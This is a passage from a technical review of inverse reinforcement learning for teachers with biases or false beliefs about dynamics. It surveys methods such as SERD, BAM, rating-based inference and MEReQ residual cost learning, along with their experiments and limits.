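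| Steep discounting | Lowers the discount factor | γ | Loses interest in rewards gradually as they get further away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Shrinks future value by an amount that depends on its size | k | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future little |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to the power n, then rescales | n | Treats the likeliest outcome as nearly certain when n is large |
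| Optimism or pessimism | Gives outcomes more or less weight according to their value | ω | Takes risks in the expectation of good luck, or avoids them in the expectation of bad |
| Loss aversion | Compresses rewards and multiplies losses | c | Gives up gains to avoid losses |
| Extremal preference | Replaces the sum of rewards, partly or wholly, with their maximum | α | Cares about the best moment and neglects duration |

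Illusion of control and optimism change the transition probabilities, so they amount to false beliefs, but ones in which P_T is a distortion of P with a single parameter. Under optimism, the distortion depends on how good each outcome is, so P_T changes whenever the reward does.

Chan and colleagues used simulated teachers because researchers can't assign a real person one bias or look up the person's true reward. In 20 random decision processes with 10 states each, the learner knew the type and strength of the teacher's bias and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates from up to 30 recorded steps of the teacher's behavior. For every bias except loss aversion, a teacher with some strength of that bias was more informative than an optimal teacher.

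A biased teacher's behaviour can depend more on the reward than an optimal teacher's does. In a small grid world with a hole, an optimal teacher always took the detour to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A teacher with a planning horizon of 5 went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so a learner that knew the horizon could tell whether the smaller reward had value.

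The result was similar in a simulated driving task, where a car merged into traffic and the learner chose among four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward. It was 0.69 for a teacher with a planning horizon of 3, 0.82 for a horizon of 5 and 1.38 for a horizon of 7. Giving all four rewards equal probability would produce a log loss of 1.39, so the learner inferred almost nothing from the most far-sighted teacher, who merged in much the same way under every reward.

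The advantage depends on the learner knowing the teacher's bias. When the learner treated biased teachers as soft-optimal, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the data. In the grid world, a teacher with a horizon of 4 or less walked to a nearby reward without taking a distant one into account, and a learner that assumed soft-optimality concluded that the distant reward could not be much better. In many cases, though, a learner with a roughly correct model of the bias did better than one that assumed soft-optimality, even if it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook a short horizon for steep discounting.

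### What the teacher is able to demonstrate

Some teachers know the physics and the best plan but can't carry it out. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The best this person can manage is to spill three-quarters of the cup. Written with costs, their model gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) = exp(−βC(ξ)) / Σ_{ξ′∈Ξ} exp(−βC(ξ′))

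where C is the total cost and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The limit lies in Ξ, the choice set, which contains only the trajectories that this person can produce. If the learner wrongly includes trajectories that keep the cup upright, it concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee. If it includes only trajectories that spill at least as much, the same demonstration is evidence of a wish to keep the cup upright.

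The learner doesn't know which trajectories were available to the teacher, so it may assume a set that is too large or too small. Jonnavittula and Losey analysed both errors for a teacher who always picks the best available trajectory. A set that is too large can make the learner certain of the wrong reward, whereas with one that is too small, the learner at worst learns nothing, because a set containing only the demonstration is compatible with every reward. They therefore recommend erring on the side of a smaller set.

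Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, since they try to show good trajectories. If a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstration itself. They add small random deformations to it, and they look for similar trajectories that need fewer joystick inputs and for others in which the inputs change less.

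In a user study, 10 students controlled a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick, in three tasks that made the desired movement hard or impossible to demonstrate. A learner that assumed the students could produce any trajectory copied the flaws in their demonstrations. The new method estimated the intended reward more accurately, and participants rated it higher than the alternatives (p < 0.01). The method relies on the generated trajectories being worse than the demonstration, so if holding the joystick still kept the cup more upright than the demonstration did, the method would infer that the student wanted to spill it.

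### Decisions with an information cost

Another approach puts a price on deliberation itself. In inverse bounded rational control, which Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, introduced, the teacher starts from a default policy π_0, such as a habit or a clinical guideline, and pays for departing from it. In terms of costs, the resulting policy is

π(a|z) ∝ π_0(a) exp(−Q(z,a)/α)

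where z is the teacher's belief about the current state, which the teacher can't observe directly. The parameter α is the price of departing from the default. When α is large, the teacher sticks to the default even if another action is much better, and when it is close to zero, the teacher nearly always takes the best action. A soft-optimal teacher is the special case with a uniform default and no other information costs. With an uneven default, the model can explain why a person keeps making a habitual choice that a soft-optimal teacher with the same cost would usually avoid.

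Two further parameters concern beliefs. β sets the penalty for departing from an unbiased model of the world, and a small positive value produces optimism. η sets the penalty for surprise when new evidence changes the teacher's beliefs. The framework can therefore estimate limited deliberation and distorted beliefs separately.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this approach on simulated doctors who could order more tests or announce a diagnosis. A test cost 1 and was right 70 per cent of the time, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and a wrong one lost 36. Two biased doctors tended to announce a diagnosis after two positive tests, whereas an unbiased doctor would wait for a third. One overestimated how much the tests revealed. The other interpreted the evidence correctly but was reluctant to keep revising its beliefs, so it decided on less evidence.

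Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish the two doctors. It estimated the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one as −2.70 for the first doctor and −2.60 for the second, when the true ratio was −3.60. Both doctors therefore seemed to care too little about errors. Given 1,000 simulated trajectories, the new method recovered their different biases. But the researchers had given it the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find the reward and the biases together.

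Jarrett and colleagues also fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, again with a reward chosen in advance. The estimate of β was 3.86 for all patients and 2,265 for those over 75, which suggests that clinicians were closer to neutral in their beliefs about older patients. They offer these estimates as an "as-if" description of behaviour, not an account of how clinicians actually think.

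### Learning the planner from data

All these models require a researcher to choose the type of planning limit in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show how a wrong choice can mislead the learner. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

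Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself, a function that takes a model of the world and a reward and returns a policy. Since data alone can't separate an arbitrary planner from the reward, they needed assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that the teacher plans in the same way in similar environments.

Algorithm 1 also assumes that the learner knows the teacher's reward in some tasks. It trains a planner to reproduce the teacher's behaviour in those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the teacher is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses the planner to make initial estimates of the rewards, then adjusts the planner and the estimates together. In both algorithms the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose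 layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network is differentiable, so the learner can backpropagate errors in the predicted actions to adjust the reward estimates.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grid worlds, 8,000 demonstrations and 12 simulated teachers. Six teachers had no random noise: one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, one was underconfident about this, and two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of which anticipated its future temptations. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that the resulting plans earned.

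| Planner used for inference | Average over 12 teachers | Optimal teacher | Optimal teacher with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained on a soft-optimal agent | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner that assumes a near-optimal teacher | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than fixing it in advance. Without initial training on an optimal agent, however, Algorithm 2's average fell to 2.6 per cent. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For an optimal teacher, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score by about 10 percentage points. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

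Their detailed results support that conclusion only for teachers without noise. The exact planner beat both algorithms on all six of these teachers, including the short-sighted one (87.5 per cent, against 81.0 and 82.6), although it made no allowance for bias. The task probably helped the exact planner, because a teacher who ends up on the best square reveals where it is, however poor the route. With noisy teachers, the exact planner usually did much worse than the learned ones because it had to treat every random step as a preference. Shah and colleagues suggest combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

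## Estimating the teacher's model and the cost together

If the learner knew the teacher's model, it could plan with that model instead of the true dynamics. The real cost would then predict the teacher's choices correctly without a cost residual. But the learner can't observe the teacher's model or cost, so several algorithms estimate both from behaviour. This amounts to estimating the cost and the dynamics residual P_T − P together.

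The two-route example shows the difficulty. Let x be the cost of walking the short route and q the teacher's estimate of the probability of a fall. If the learner knows that a fall costs 100, it can infer from the teacher's choices only that x + 100q = 34.3. The true values are x = 1 and q = 1/3, but x = 14.3 with q = 0.2 predicts the same choices, and so does x = 34.3 with q = 0. To choose among such pairs, an algorithm needs more data or another assumption.

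### One likelihood for both unknowns

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, gave the problem a general form. Their method, SERD for short, takes only recorded trajectories as input. The learner estimates the cost, the teacher's model P_T and the true dynamics P, each with its own parameters, by making the record as probable as possible. Apart from the starting state, the log-probability of a trajectory is

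Σ_t [ log π_T(a_t|s_t) + log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ]

The teacher's actions enter through π_T, which depends on the cost and on P_T. The outcomes enter through P alone.

To improve the parameters, the learner has to work out how each one changes the expected total cost Q. Writing ∂ for the derivative with respect to any parameter of the cost or of P_T, the equation is

∂Q(s,a) = ∂c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ ∂P_T(s′|s,a) J_T(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P_T(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π_T(a′|s′) ∂Q(s′,a′)

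The term with ∂P_T gives the immediate effect of a change in belief. It multiplies a change in probabilities by the cost-to-go, as the formula for the cost residual does. The last term adds the effects on later decisions. Since ∂Q appears on both sides, the learner solves the equation by repeated substitution. Herman and colleagues proved that this converges to a single answer.

The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of the dynamics by counting recorded transitions. It then runs the same two loops as ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation, except that the outer loop adjusts the dynamics as well as the cost.

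This procedure does not favour the true combination of cost and belief over another that fits equally well. In the two-route example, the likelihood depends only on x + 100q, so plain gradient ascent on x and q moves q a hundred times as far as x. If it starts from x = 0 and q = 0, it stops near x = 0.003 and q = 0.343. If it starts from x = 10 and q = 0, it stops near x = 10 and q = 0.243.

This problem did not arise in Herman and colleagues' experiments, because their simulated teacher had correct beliefs and the learner assumed they were correct, using one set of parameters for both P_T and P. The teacher travelled across a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so the teacher had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable paths. The learner estimated 45 transition parameters and two reward weights.

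When the teacher's model and the real dynamics share parameters, the teacher's actions provide information about the real dynamics. For example, a traveller's detour around a forest suggests that movement inside it is unreliable, even if the record contains no steps there. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations for a good fit than a learner that estimated the dynamics first and the reward afterwards. Its transition model was also more accurate, and its estimated reward and dynamics predicted behaviour better when transferred to a second satellite image.

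These gains in data efficiency apply to a teacher who knows the terrain. If the teacher were wrong about the forest, the shared parameters would be a compromise between what the teacher expected and what happened. The more closely they fit what happened, the more the teacher's error would again distort the estimated cost.

### Several tasks in one environment

*Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to a teacher who trains a robot on several tasks in the same environment. Its algorithm, Behavior Aware Modeling (BAM), fits one dynamics model for all the tasks and a separate cost for each. It uses the teacher's demonstrations, the teacher's positive or negative feedback on the robot's own attempts, and the transitions that occur along the way. The feedback model assumes that praise is more likely the better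 the robot's action is compared with the average action in that state. BAM adds up the log-probabilities of all these data and alternates between improving the costs and improving the dynamics model.

In one simulated environment, the robot had to pass through a doorway to reach any of four goals. Good demonstrations never run into the wall, so the data contained no failed moves. BAM still located the doorway, because the demonstrated routes made sense only if the wall blocked every other path. A standard learner, which estimated the dynamics from transitions alone, had to account for the doorway separately in each task's cost function.

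Loftin and colleagues also tested a kind of cost residual, a single shared cost function that the learner added to each task's own cost. In most environments it offered little advantage over having no shared term, and it did harm in a domain where the robot could change the direction of gravity. A shared cost can make a square undesirable, but it can't represent where an untried action would lead. The comparison also favoured BAM because the researchers gave it a small family of plausible dynamics models, whereas the shared cost had many more free parameters.

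In a study with 58 online participants, each person trained three robots, each controlled by a different algorithm, in each of two environments. A session counted as a success if the learned policies earned at least 80 per cent of the best possible return. BAM succeeded in 57 of 116 sessions, the standard learner in 34, and behavioural cloning, which copies the teacher's actions, in 7. But in the doorway environment BAM's lead almost disappeared, with 5 successes out of 27 against 4 for each of the others. BAM still needed fewer demonstrated and practice actions there to reach the threshold.

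BAM assumes that P_T equals P, which is reasonable for a teacher who knows the building well. A mistaken teacher would cause an error in the robot's model of the world, which is different from the error in the cost residual. If the teacher wrongly thought a corridor was blocked, the robot could infer the right costs and still never use the corridor, because its model would contain the same false belief. Experience could correct the model, but only if the robot tried the corridor.

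### Learning the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues allow P_T to differ from P and estimate P_T before any unknown cost. The teacher first performs tasks with costs known to the learner. In the two-route example, a learner given x = 1 can infer that q = 1/3. The learner then uses the estimated beliefs to infer the costs of new tasks. The method requires the true dynamics and assumes that the teacher's beliefs don't change.

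Recorded transitions reveal only P, so the learner estimates P_T from the actions alone. It keeps a separate function Q_i for each training task i and a single P_T for all of them. For each state and action, it measures how far Q_i is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation:

δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ_s′ P_T(s′|s,a) [c_i(s,a,s′) + γ J_i(s′)]

It then adjusts Q_i and P_T together to minimise

−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

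where the first sum runs over the recorded actions and the second over all tasks, states and actions. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Many authors call δ a Bellman residual, but it measures an inconsistency in the learner's own estimates, so it is neither a dynamics residual nor a cost residual. The penalty saves the learner from solving a complete planning problem at every step. When there are too many states to check, the learner samples some of them and assumes that the teacher expects a single outcome from each action.

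One training task is not enough, because the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the teacher expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried an optional restriction, under which the teacher may confuse one action with another but can't expect an outcome that no real action produces.

They first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with simulated users who had mixed up the controls. The estimates of P_T improved with more tasks, and were much better when the user confused the controls in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square. The restriction helped when the confusion was uniform and had mixed effects when it varied. In another test, the simulated user steered a moving point towards a target. The arrow keys controlled the point's acceleration,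 but the user believed they controlled its velocity and there was no inertia. From 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, the learner recovered both misconceptions.

Once the learner has P_T, it can infer new costs with P_T in place of P, as it did for the grid-world teacher with false beliefs. In the same experiment, a variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Much of that gap is probably due to the two-step method's use of known rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct dynamics then usually became too hard to learn.

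### Carrying out what the teacher intended

An estimate of P_T can be useful even when the cost remains unknown. When a person at the controls chooses an action a_h, P_T predicts where the person expects to end up. A machine that knows the true dynamics can then choose the action whose real outcome is most similar:

a* = argmin_a KL( P_T(·|s,a_h) ‖ P(·|s,a) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If someone presses "left" believing that it moves the robot down, the machine moves the robot down.

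Reddy and colleagues tested this form of assistance in their Lunar Lander study. Each of the 12 participants played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. To represent the players' beliefs, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and estimated how much weight to give each. Game speed mattered most, and the fitted beliefs corresponded to a slower game than the real one.

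With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and the players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it steady. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Each player's assistance used a model fitted to the unassisted games of earlier players. A model fitted later to the player's own games was the same, so the players seem to have shared a misconception.

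However, a slower game would also help people who understand the physics but react too slowly, and the estimation procedure attributes every systematic error to belief. The researchers did not compare their assistance with a simpler aid that only slowed the craft down, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. The study also used known rewards throughout, so the evidence that an estimated P_T helps to recover an unknown cost comes from the simulated grid world.

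The transfer rule corrects the effect of a command but not the plan behind it. A teacher who takes the detour because they wrongly believe the short route is dangerous still knows what the controls do on the detour, so the machine would help them take it. To correct the plan, the machine would need the teacher's cost function and would have to plan again with P.

### Inferring both from ratings

Tasks with known costs are not always available. Gong and Zhang instead estimate beliefs and preferences at the same time, using a person's ratings of a robot's behaviour. The robot acts at random, so the ratings cover many actions that a sensible demonstrator would avoid. The learner knows the robot's true dynamics, and its model of the person works as follows. From their own reward function and their beliefs about the robot, the person forms an expectation of how the robot should act. They then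 give a higher rating the better the robot's n actions match it:

expected rating = highest rating × [π(a_1|s_1) × … × π(a_n|s_n)]^(1/n)

Actual ratings vary around this value with Gaussian noise.

Computing the exact probability of every combination of reward and belief given the ratings is too difficult, so Gong and Zhang use variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution to be as close as possible to the exact one. Their simpler distribution combines a Gaussian over the reward weights with a separate Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) for each state and action. In each round, the learner samples rewards and beliefs, computes the behaviour the person would expect under each sample, and compares the predicted ratings with the real ones. It then shifts the distributions towards the samples that fit the ratings and the priors better.

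This approximation treats the reward and the beliefs as independent, which is a weakness when different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. In the two-route example, a higher q requires a lower x, and independent distributions can't represent that dependence. They are likely to concentrate around one of the combinations that fit, making the learner too confident in it.

For the simulated person with reversed "up" and "down" commands, Gong and Zhang's method estimated the reward more accurately than a SERD variant adapted to ratings (a distance from the truth of 12.2 against 16.4) and the beliefs much more accurately (0.06 against 0.38). The results were similar when the person had mixed up all four directions. In the coffee robot study, the full method's estimates of both beliefs and preferences agreed with what the participants had said before rating anything.

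Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that learning the transition function makes the ambiguity worse. Their method relies on the assumed distributions to choose between explanations. It also relies on the rating model, which assumes that people compare the robot's actions to a plan they expect. The learner would misinterpret ratings from someone who judges only whether the coffee arrived.

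### A prior on the teacher's accuracy

Researchers can also state in advance how accurate they think the teacher's model is. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this judgement into the likelihood. Their learner maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π_T(a|s) + λ log P_T(s′|s,a)

Unlike SERD with separate parameters, this objective uses the recorded next states to evaluate the teacher's model. Only the actions determine P_T when λ is zero, but a large λ forces P_T to predict those next states accurately.

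When λ is too small, the learner can explain the teacher's actions by wrongly estimating that they lead to good outcomes. Wei and colleagues showed this with a simulated teacher who walked to one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. With λ = 0.001, the estimated dynamics allowed many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. The inferred reward, whose weights sum to 1, gave the goal a weight of only 0.21 instead of the true 1. With λ = 0.5 there were fewer impossible moves and the weight rose to 0.43. Raising λ to 10 reduced the impossible moves further but left the weight almost unchanged, at 0.41.

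A large λ restricts P_T only where there are data. Elsewhere the learner can still make the teacher's choices more probable by assuming the alternatives turn out badly. Wei and colleagues show that with a large λ, the method in effect plans against the worst-case dynamics outside the data. The learned policy therefore stays away from unfamiliar situations, which is useful for a robot that must learn from a fixed dataset without experimenting.

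They also derived a bound on the performance gap between the learner and the expert. The contribution of the policy error scales with 1/(1 − γ), while the dynamics error contributes its square root multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even a small dynamics error can make the guarantee very weak. They therefore expect methods that don't encourage accurate dynamics to perform poorly.

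Wei and colleagues then tested two versions of the algorithm on three simulated robots, with three datasets for each robot and ten expert trajectories. Their algorithms beat the other methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The version that followed the full objective usually scored higher than the version simplified for large λ, but its training was less stable.

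The experts in these tests had no false beliefs, and the robot tests measured how well the learner performed rather than whether it had found the right reward. A large λ is the wrong assumption for a mistaken teacher. Suppose the teacher in the two-route example occasionally takes the short route and always arrives safely. A large λ pushes q towards zero, and x rises to 34.3 to compensate. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased teachers to future work.

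### Beliefs and costs in human movement

Neuroscientists also estimate beliefs about dynamics, which they call an internal model, but to learn how the brain controls the body. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes the hypothesis that the brain builds a model of how its commands change the state of the body and the world. Estimation is harder here because the person or animal sees the world imprecisely, and the researcher does not know what it saw.

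*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced a method that treats an animal as acting optimally under assumptions that may be false. The researcher infers those assumptions together with the animal's subjective rewards. The original method handled discrete, partially observed problems, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* extended it to continuous movement. The extended version separates the real world's parameters φ, which the researcher knows, from the parameters θ, which describe the animal's beliefs, sensory noise and rewards.

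Before looking at any behaviour, the researchers train a neural network to act well for every value of θ in a chosen range, with θ as one of its inputs. They then keep the network fixed and search for the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Because the network is already trained, the learner doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for each guess at θ. The animal's observations are hidden, so the learner repeatedly samples what the animal might have seen and uses those samples to improve θ.

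The method succeeded on a simulated agent in a task called "catching fireflies", which neuroscientists also give to real animals. But it can only find beliefs that the researchers included in the family of models. If an animal has a misconception outside that family, the method will fit the resulting behavior as closely as it can by adjusting other parameters, possibly the rewards.

Other work focuses on noise. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) infers costs from human movement with a model in which the noise depends on the size of the signal. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to non-linear systems. The learner in the second paper sees only the resulting movement, not the person's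 muscle commands, observations or estimate of the current state.

The next position in such a record depends on all the earlier ones, because they shaped what the person believed. Straub and colleagues make the calculation manageable by treating the true state and the person's estimate of it as one combined system, whose next state depends only on its present one. For given parameters, the learner uses linear approximations to work out how the person would act and update their estimate. Then, at each step of the record, it predicts the next position, scores the prediction, and uses the actual position to revise its distribution over what the person believed. The sum of the scores is the log-likelihood, which the learner maximises by gradient ascent.

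This makes it possible to tell costs from perceptual uncertainty when both affect the same movement. Suppose someone in a dark room walks towards a lamp before heading for the door. They may see poorly and need to find out where they are, or they may hardly mind the extra distance. Straub and colleagues report that their method distinguished the two influences in a simulated problem of this kind. The version they derive assumes that the person's estimates follow the same dynamics function as the world, so it separates the cost from poor perception, not from a false belief about how the world responds. Their general formulation also allows the person's belief update to use a different function, which is where a mistaken P_T would enter.

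### Newer approaches

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is known, so it needs no explicit model of the teacher. The method scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark with suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor.

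For a researcher who wants only the cost and has many labelled examples, this approach is better than the two-step method of Reddy and colleagues, which was tested for reward learning in a small grid world. But it requires new teachers to behave like those in the examples, so a teacher with an unfamiliar misconception could mislead the learner. It also does not estimate P_T, which assisted control requires.

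*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed over time. Earlier methods, including that of Reddy and colleagues, make this assumption. But a Lunar Lander player who keeps crashing will probably revise their beliefs about gravity, and a P_T fitted to the early games will then be inaccurate for the later ones. Neither newer approach estimates false beliefs and preferences together. On that problem, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) still described Gong and Zhang's method as the one that goes a step further than SERD.

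| Method | Data and knowledge required | Main assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERD (Herman and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Known parametric forms for the cost, P_T and P | Simulated teacher with correct beliefs |
| BAM (Loftin and colleagues) | Demonstrations and feedback on several tasks, observed transitions | P_T equals P and is the same for every task | Simulated teachers with correct beliefs; 58 people |
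| Two-step method (Reddy and colleagues) | Demonstrations on tasks with known costs, then on new tasks; true dynamics | Beliefs stay fixed across tasks | Simulated users with false beliefs; 12 people |
| Rating-based method (Gong and Zhang) | Ratings of robot behaviour; true dynamics | Ratings reflect a match with expected behaviour; priors on rewards and beliefs | Simulated people with false beliefs; 24 people |
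| Accuracy prior (Wei and colleagues) | Demonstrations and a fixed set of transitions | A chosen level of accuracy λ for P_T | Simulated experts with correct beliefs |
| Inverse rational control, continuous version | Recorded states and actions; true dynamics | A family of models that includes the teacher's beliefs and rewards | Simulated animals |
| Inverse optimal control from movement (Straub and colleagues) | Recorded movements only | Known parametric forms for dynamics, noise and cost; linear approximations | Two classic control tasks; navigation and reaching; a simulated information-seeking task |
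| Supervised reward inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Many examples of behaviour with known rewards | New behaviour resembles the examples | An earlier benchmark; simulated robot tasks |

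## Adding a correction to the dynamics, the cost or the policy

A learner that already has a rough model doesn't have to estimate everything from nothing. It can keep the model as a base and learn only a correction. The correction can go in three places:

- dynamics: P_0(s′|s,a) + Δ_P(s′|s,a)
- cost: c_0(s,a) + c_R(s,a)
- policy: a_0 + Δ_a(s)

Here P_0, c_0 and a_0 are the base dynamics, base cost and base action, and the second term in each line is the residual.

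### Correcting the learner's model of the world

Engineers often have equations that describe part of a system well and the rest badly. Schoch and Ryll (2026), in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, add a neural network to such equations:

rate of change of the state = f_p(x,u) + M f_φ(x,u)

The state is x, the control is u, the known equations are f_p and the network is f_φ. M is a mask of zeros and ones that lets the network correct only some components of the state. In cube stacking, for example, known equations describe the robot's joints but not a cube in contact with the gripper.

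The network learns from recorded transitions, with the observed rate of change, (x_{k+1} − x_k)/Δt, as its target, where Δt is the time between records. Small errors add up when a planner feeds predictions back into the model, so Schoch and Ryll also penalise the error over several consecutive steps. Their tests included a simulated quadrotor carrying a hanging load that its equations left out. The complete system, which also learns an estimate of the costs beyond the planning horizon, improved control.

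A correction of this kind brings the learner's model closer to the true dynamics P. It is estimated from recorded transitions, so it gives no information about the teacher's model P_T. To estimate P_T − P, the learner has to fit a second correction to the teacher's actions, as Reddy and colleagues did.

Correcting the learner's model can make the inferred cost worse. Suppose that, in the two-route example, the learner's base model contains the teacher's false belief about falls. The learner then interprets the teacher's detour correctly and infers that walking the short route costs 1. It tries the short route many times, never falls, and corrects its model. If it infers the cost again with the corrected model, it gets 34.3. The learner therefore needs two models, a model of the teacher's beliefs to interpret the teacher's behavior and a model of the world to plan its own route.

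### Learning only the missing part of a cost

*MEReQ* starts from a robot that already performs a task reasonably well, using a policy π_0 that is soft-optimal for some cost c_0. A human supervisor wants the robot to minimise c_0 + c_R instead, takes control whenever the robot's behaviour departs from this goal, and later hands control back. The learner doesn't know c_0 and infers only c_R.

To use c_R without knowing c_0, the learner relies on residual Q-learning, which Li and colleagues published in 2023. Let Q_0 and J_0 be the expected total cost and the cost-to-go under the old cost, Q_1 the expected total cost under the new one, and Q_R = Q_1 − Q_0. With the temperature set to 1, the choice rule of a soft-optimal policy gives

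exp(−Q_0(s,a)) = π_0(a|s) exp(−J_0(s))

Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation for the new cost makes c_0 and J_0 cancel:

Q_R(s,a) = c_R(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) log Σ_a′ π_0(a′|s′) exp(−Q_R(s′,a′))

The new policy is then proportional to π_0(a|s) exp(−Q_R(s,a)), so the learner needs the old policy but not the old cost.

This is closely related to a standard way of adjusting a trained model, in which the new policy pays a penalty for moving away from the old one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, proved that the two coincide when c_R is the probability that a supervisor presses an emergency stop. With matching temperatures, the new policy minimises the expected discounted sum of

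c_R(s,a) + ω KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_0(·|s) )

where ω sets the strength of the penalty.

*MEReQ* writes the residual as a weighted sum of features, c_R = θ_R·f_R, with all weights starting at zero. The robot acts under supervision, and the learner records who controlled each step. If the human controlled less than a chosen share of the steps, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the learner compares the feature totals in the human's segments with those the current policy produces in a simulator. It adjusts the weights to bring the totals closer, as in ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and updates the policy by residual Q-learning. It repeats these updates until the difference is small, and then the robot acts under supervision again.

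The learner also gets some information from the periods when the human does not intervene. It treats the early part of each stretch of robot control as behaviour the human approved of, and leaves out the last part before a takeover. In the simulated bottle task described below, this cut the number of human-controlled steps needed from 3,338 to 1,707. In the other simulated tasks, it changed that number little but made training more stable.

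The tests covered four simulated tasks with a simulated supervisor and three with a real one. On the highway, the original policy changed lanes freely, while the supervisor wanted the car in the right-hand lane. In the other tasks, a robot arm had to push a wine bottle near its base, press harder when wiping a whiteboard, and grasp a pillow by its centre. The table gives the average number of human-controlled steps each method needed before the human's share of control fell to 5 per cent. The second method starts from the same policy but infers the whole cost, and the last two copy the human's actions.

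| Task and supervisor | Residual cost | Whole cost | HG-DAgger | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 1,819 | 4,330 | 1,871 | 2,284 |
| Bottle, simulated | 1,707 | 2,976 | 2,519 | 3,554 |
| Whiteboard, simulated | 925 | 1,899 | 1,268 | 4,236 |
| Pillow, simulated | 2,848 | 3,188 | 7,699 | 9,645 |
| Highway, human | 654 | 1,270 | 864 | 927 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | 564 | 450 | 524 |
| Pillow, human | 149 | 234 | 456 | 497 |

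The residual method has the lowest average in every row, but its lead over HG-DAgger on the simulated highway and in the human bottle task is well within the margin of error. With a looser target of 15 per cent, IWR needed fewer steps than the residual method in the simulated bottle task (1,290 against 1,604). Each human experiment had a single operator and three trials per method.

The simulated tests also suited the method, because each supervisor's reward was the robot's own reward plus one extra term and the learner received the relevant features in advance. In the bottle task, where the researchers could check the result against the supervisor's true reward, the learned policy scored −140.5 on average. The supervisor scored −115.9, and the method that inferred the whole cost scored −214.1.

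*MEReQ* states that it addresses a mismatch in rewards, and contrasts this with TRANSIC, in which Jiang and colleagues used human corrections to close the gap between a simulator and the real world. The equation for Q_R contains only one set of dynamics, so a supervisor with false beliefs about the dynamics would distort the residual. One residual that reproduces such a supervisor's choices is the real difference between the two costs plus a term caused by P_T − P. That term remains even if the supervisor and the robot want the same thing, and the learner treats it as a preference.

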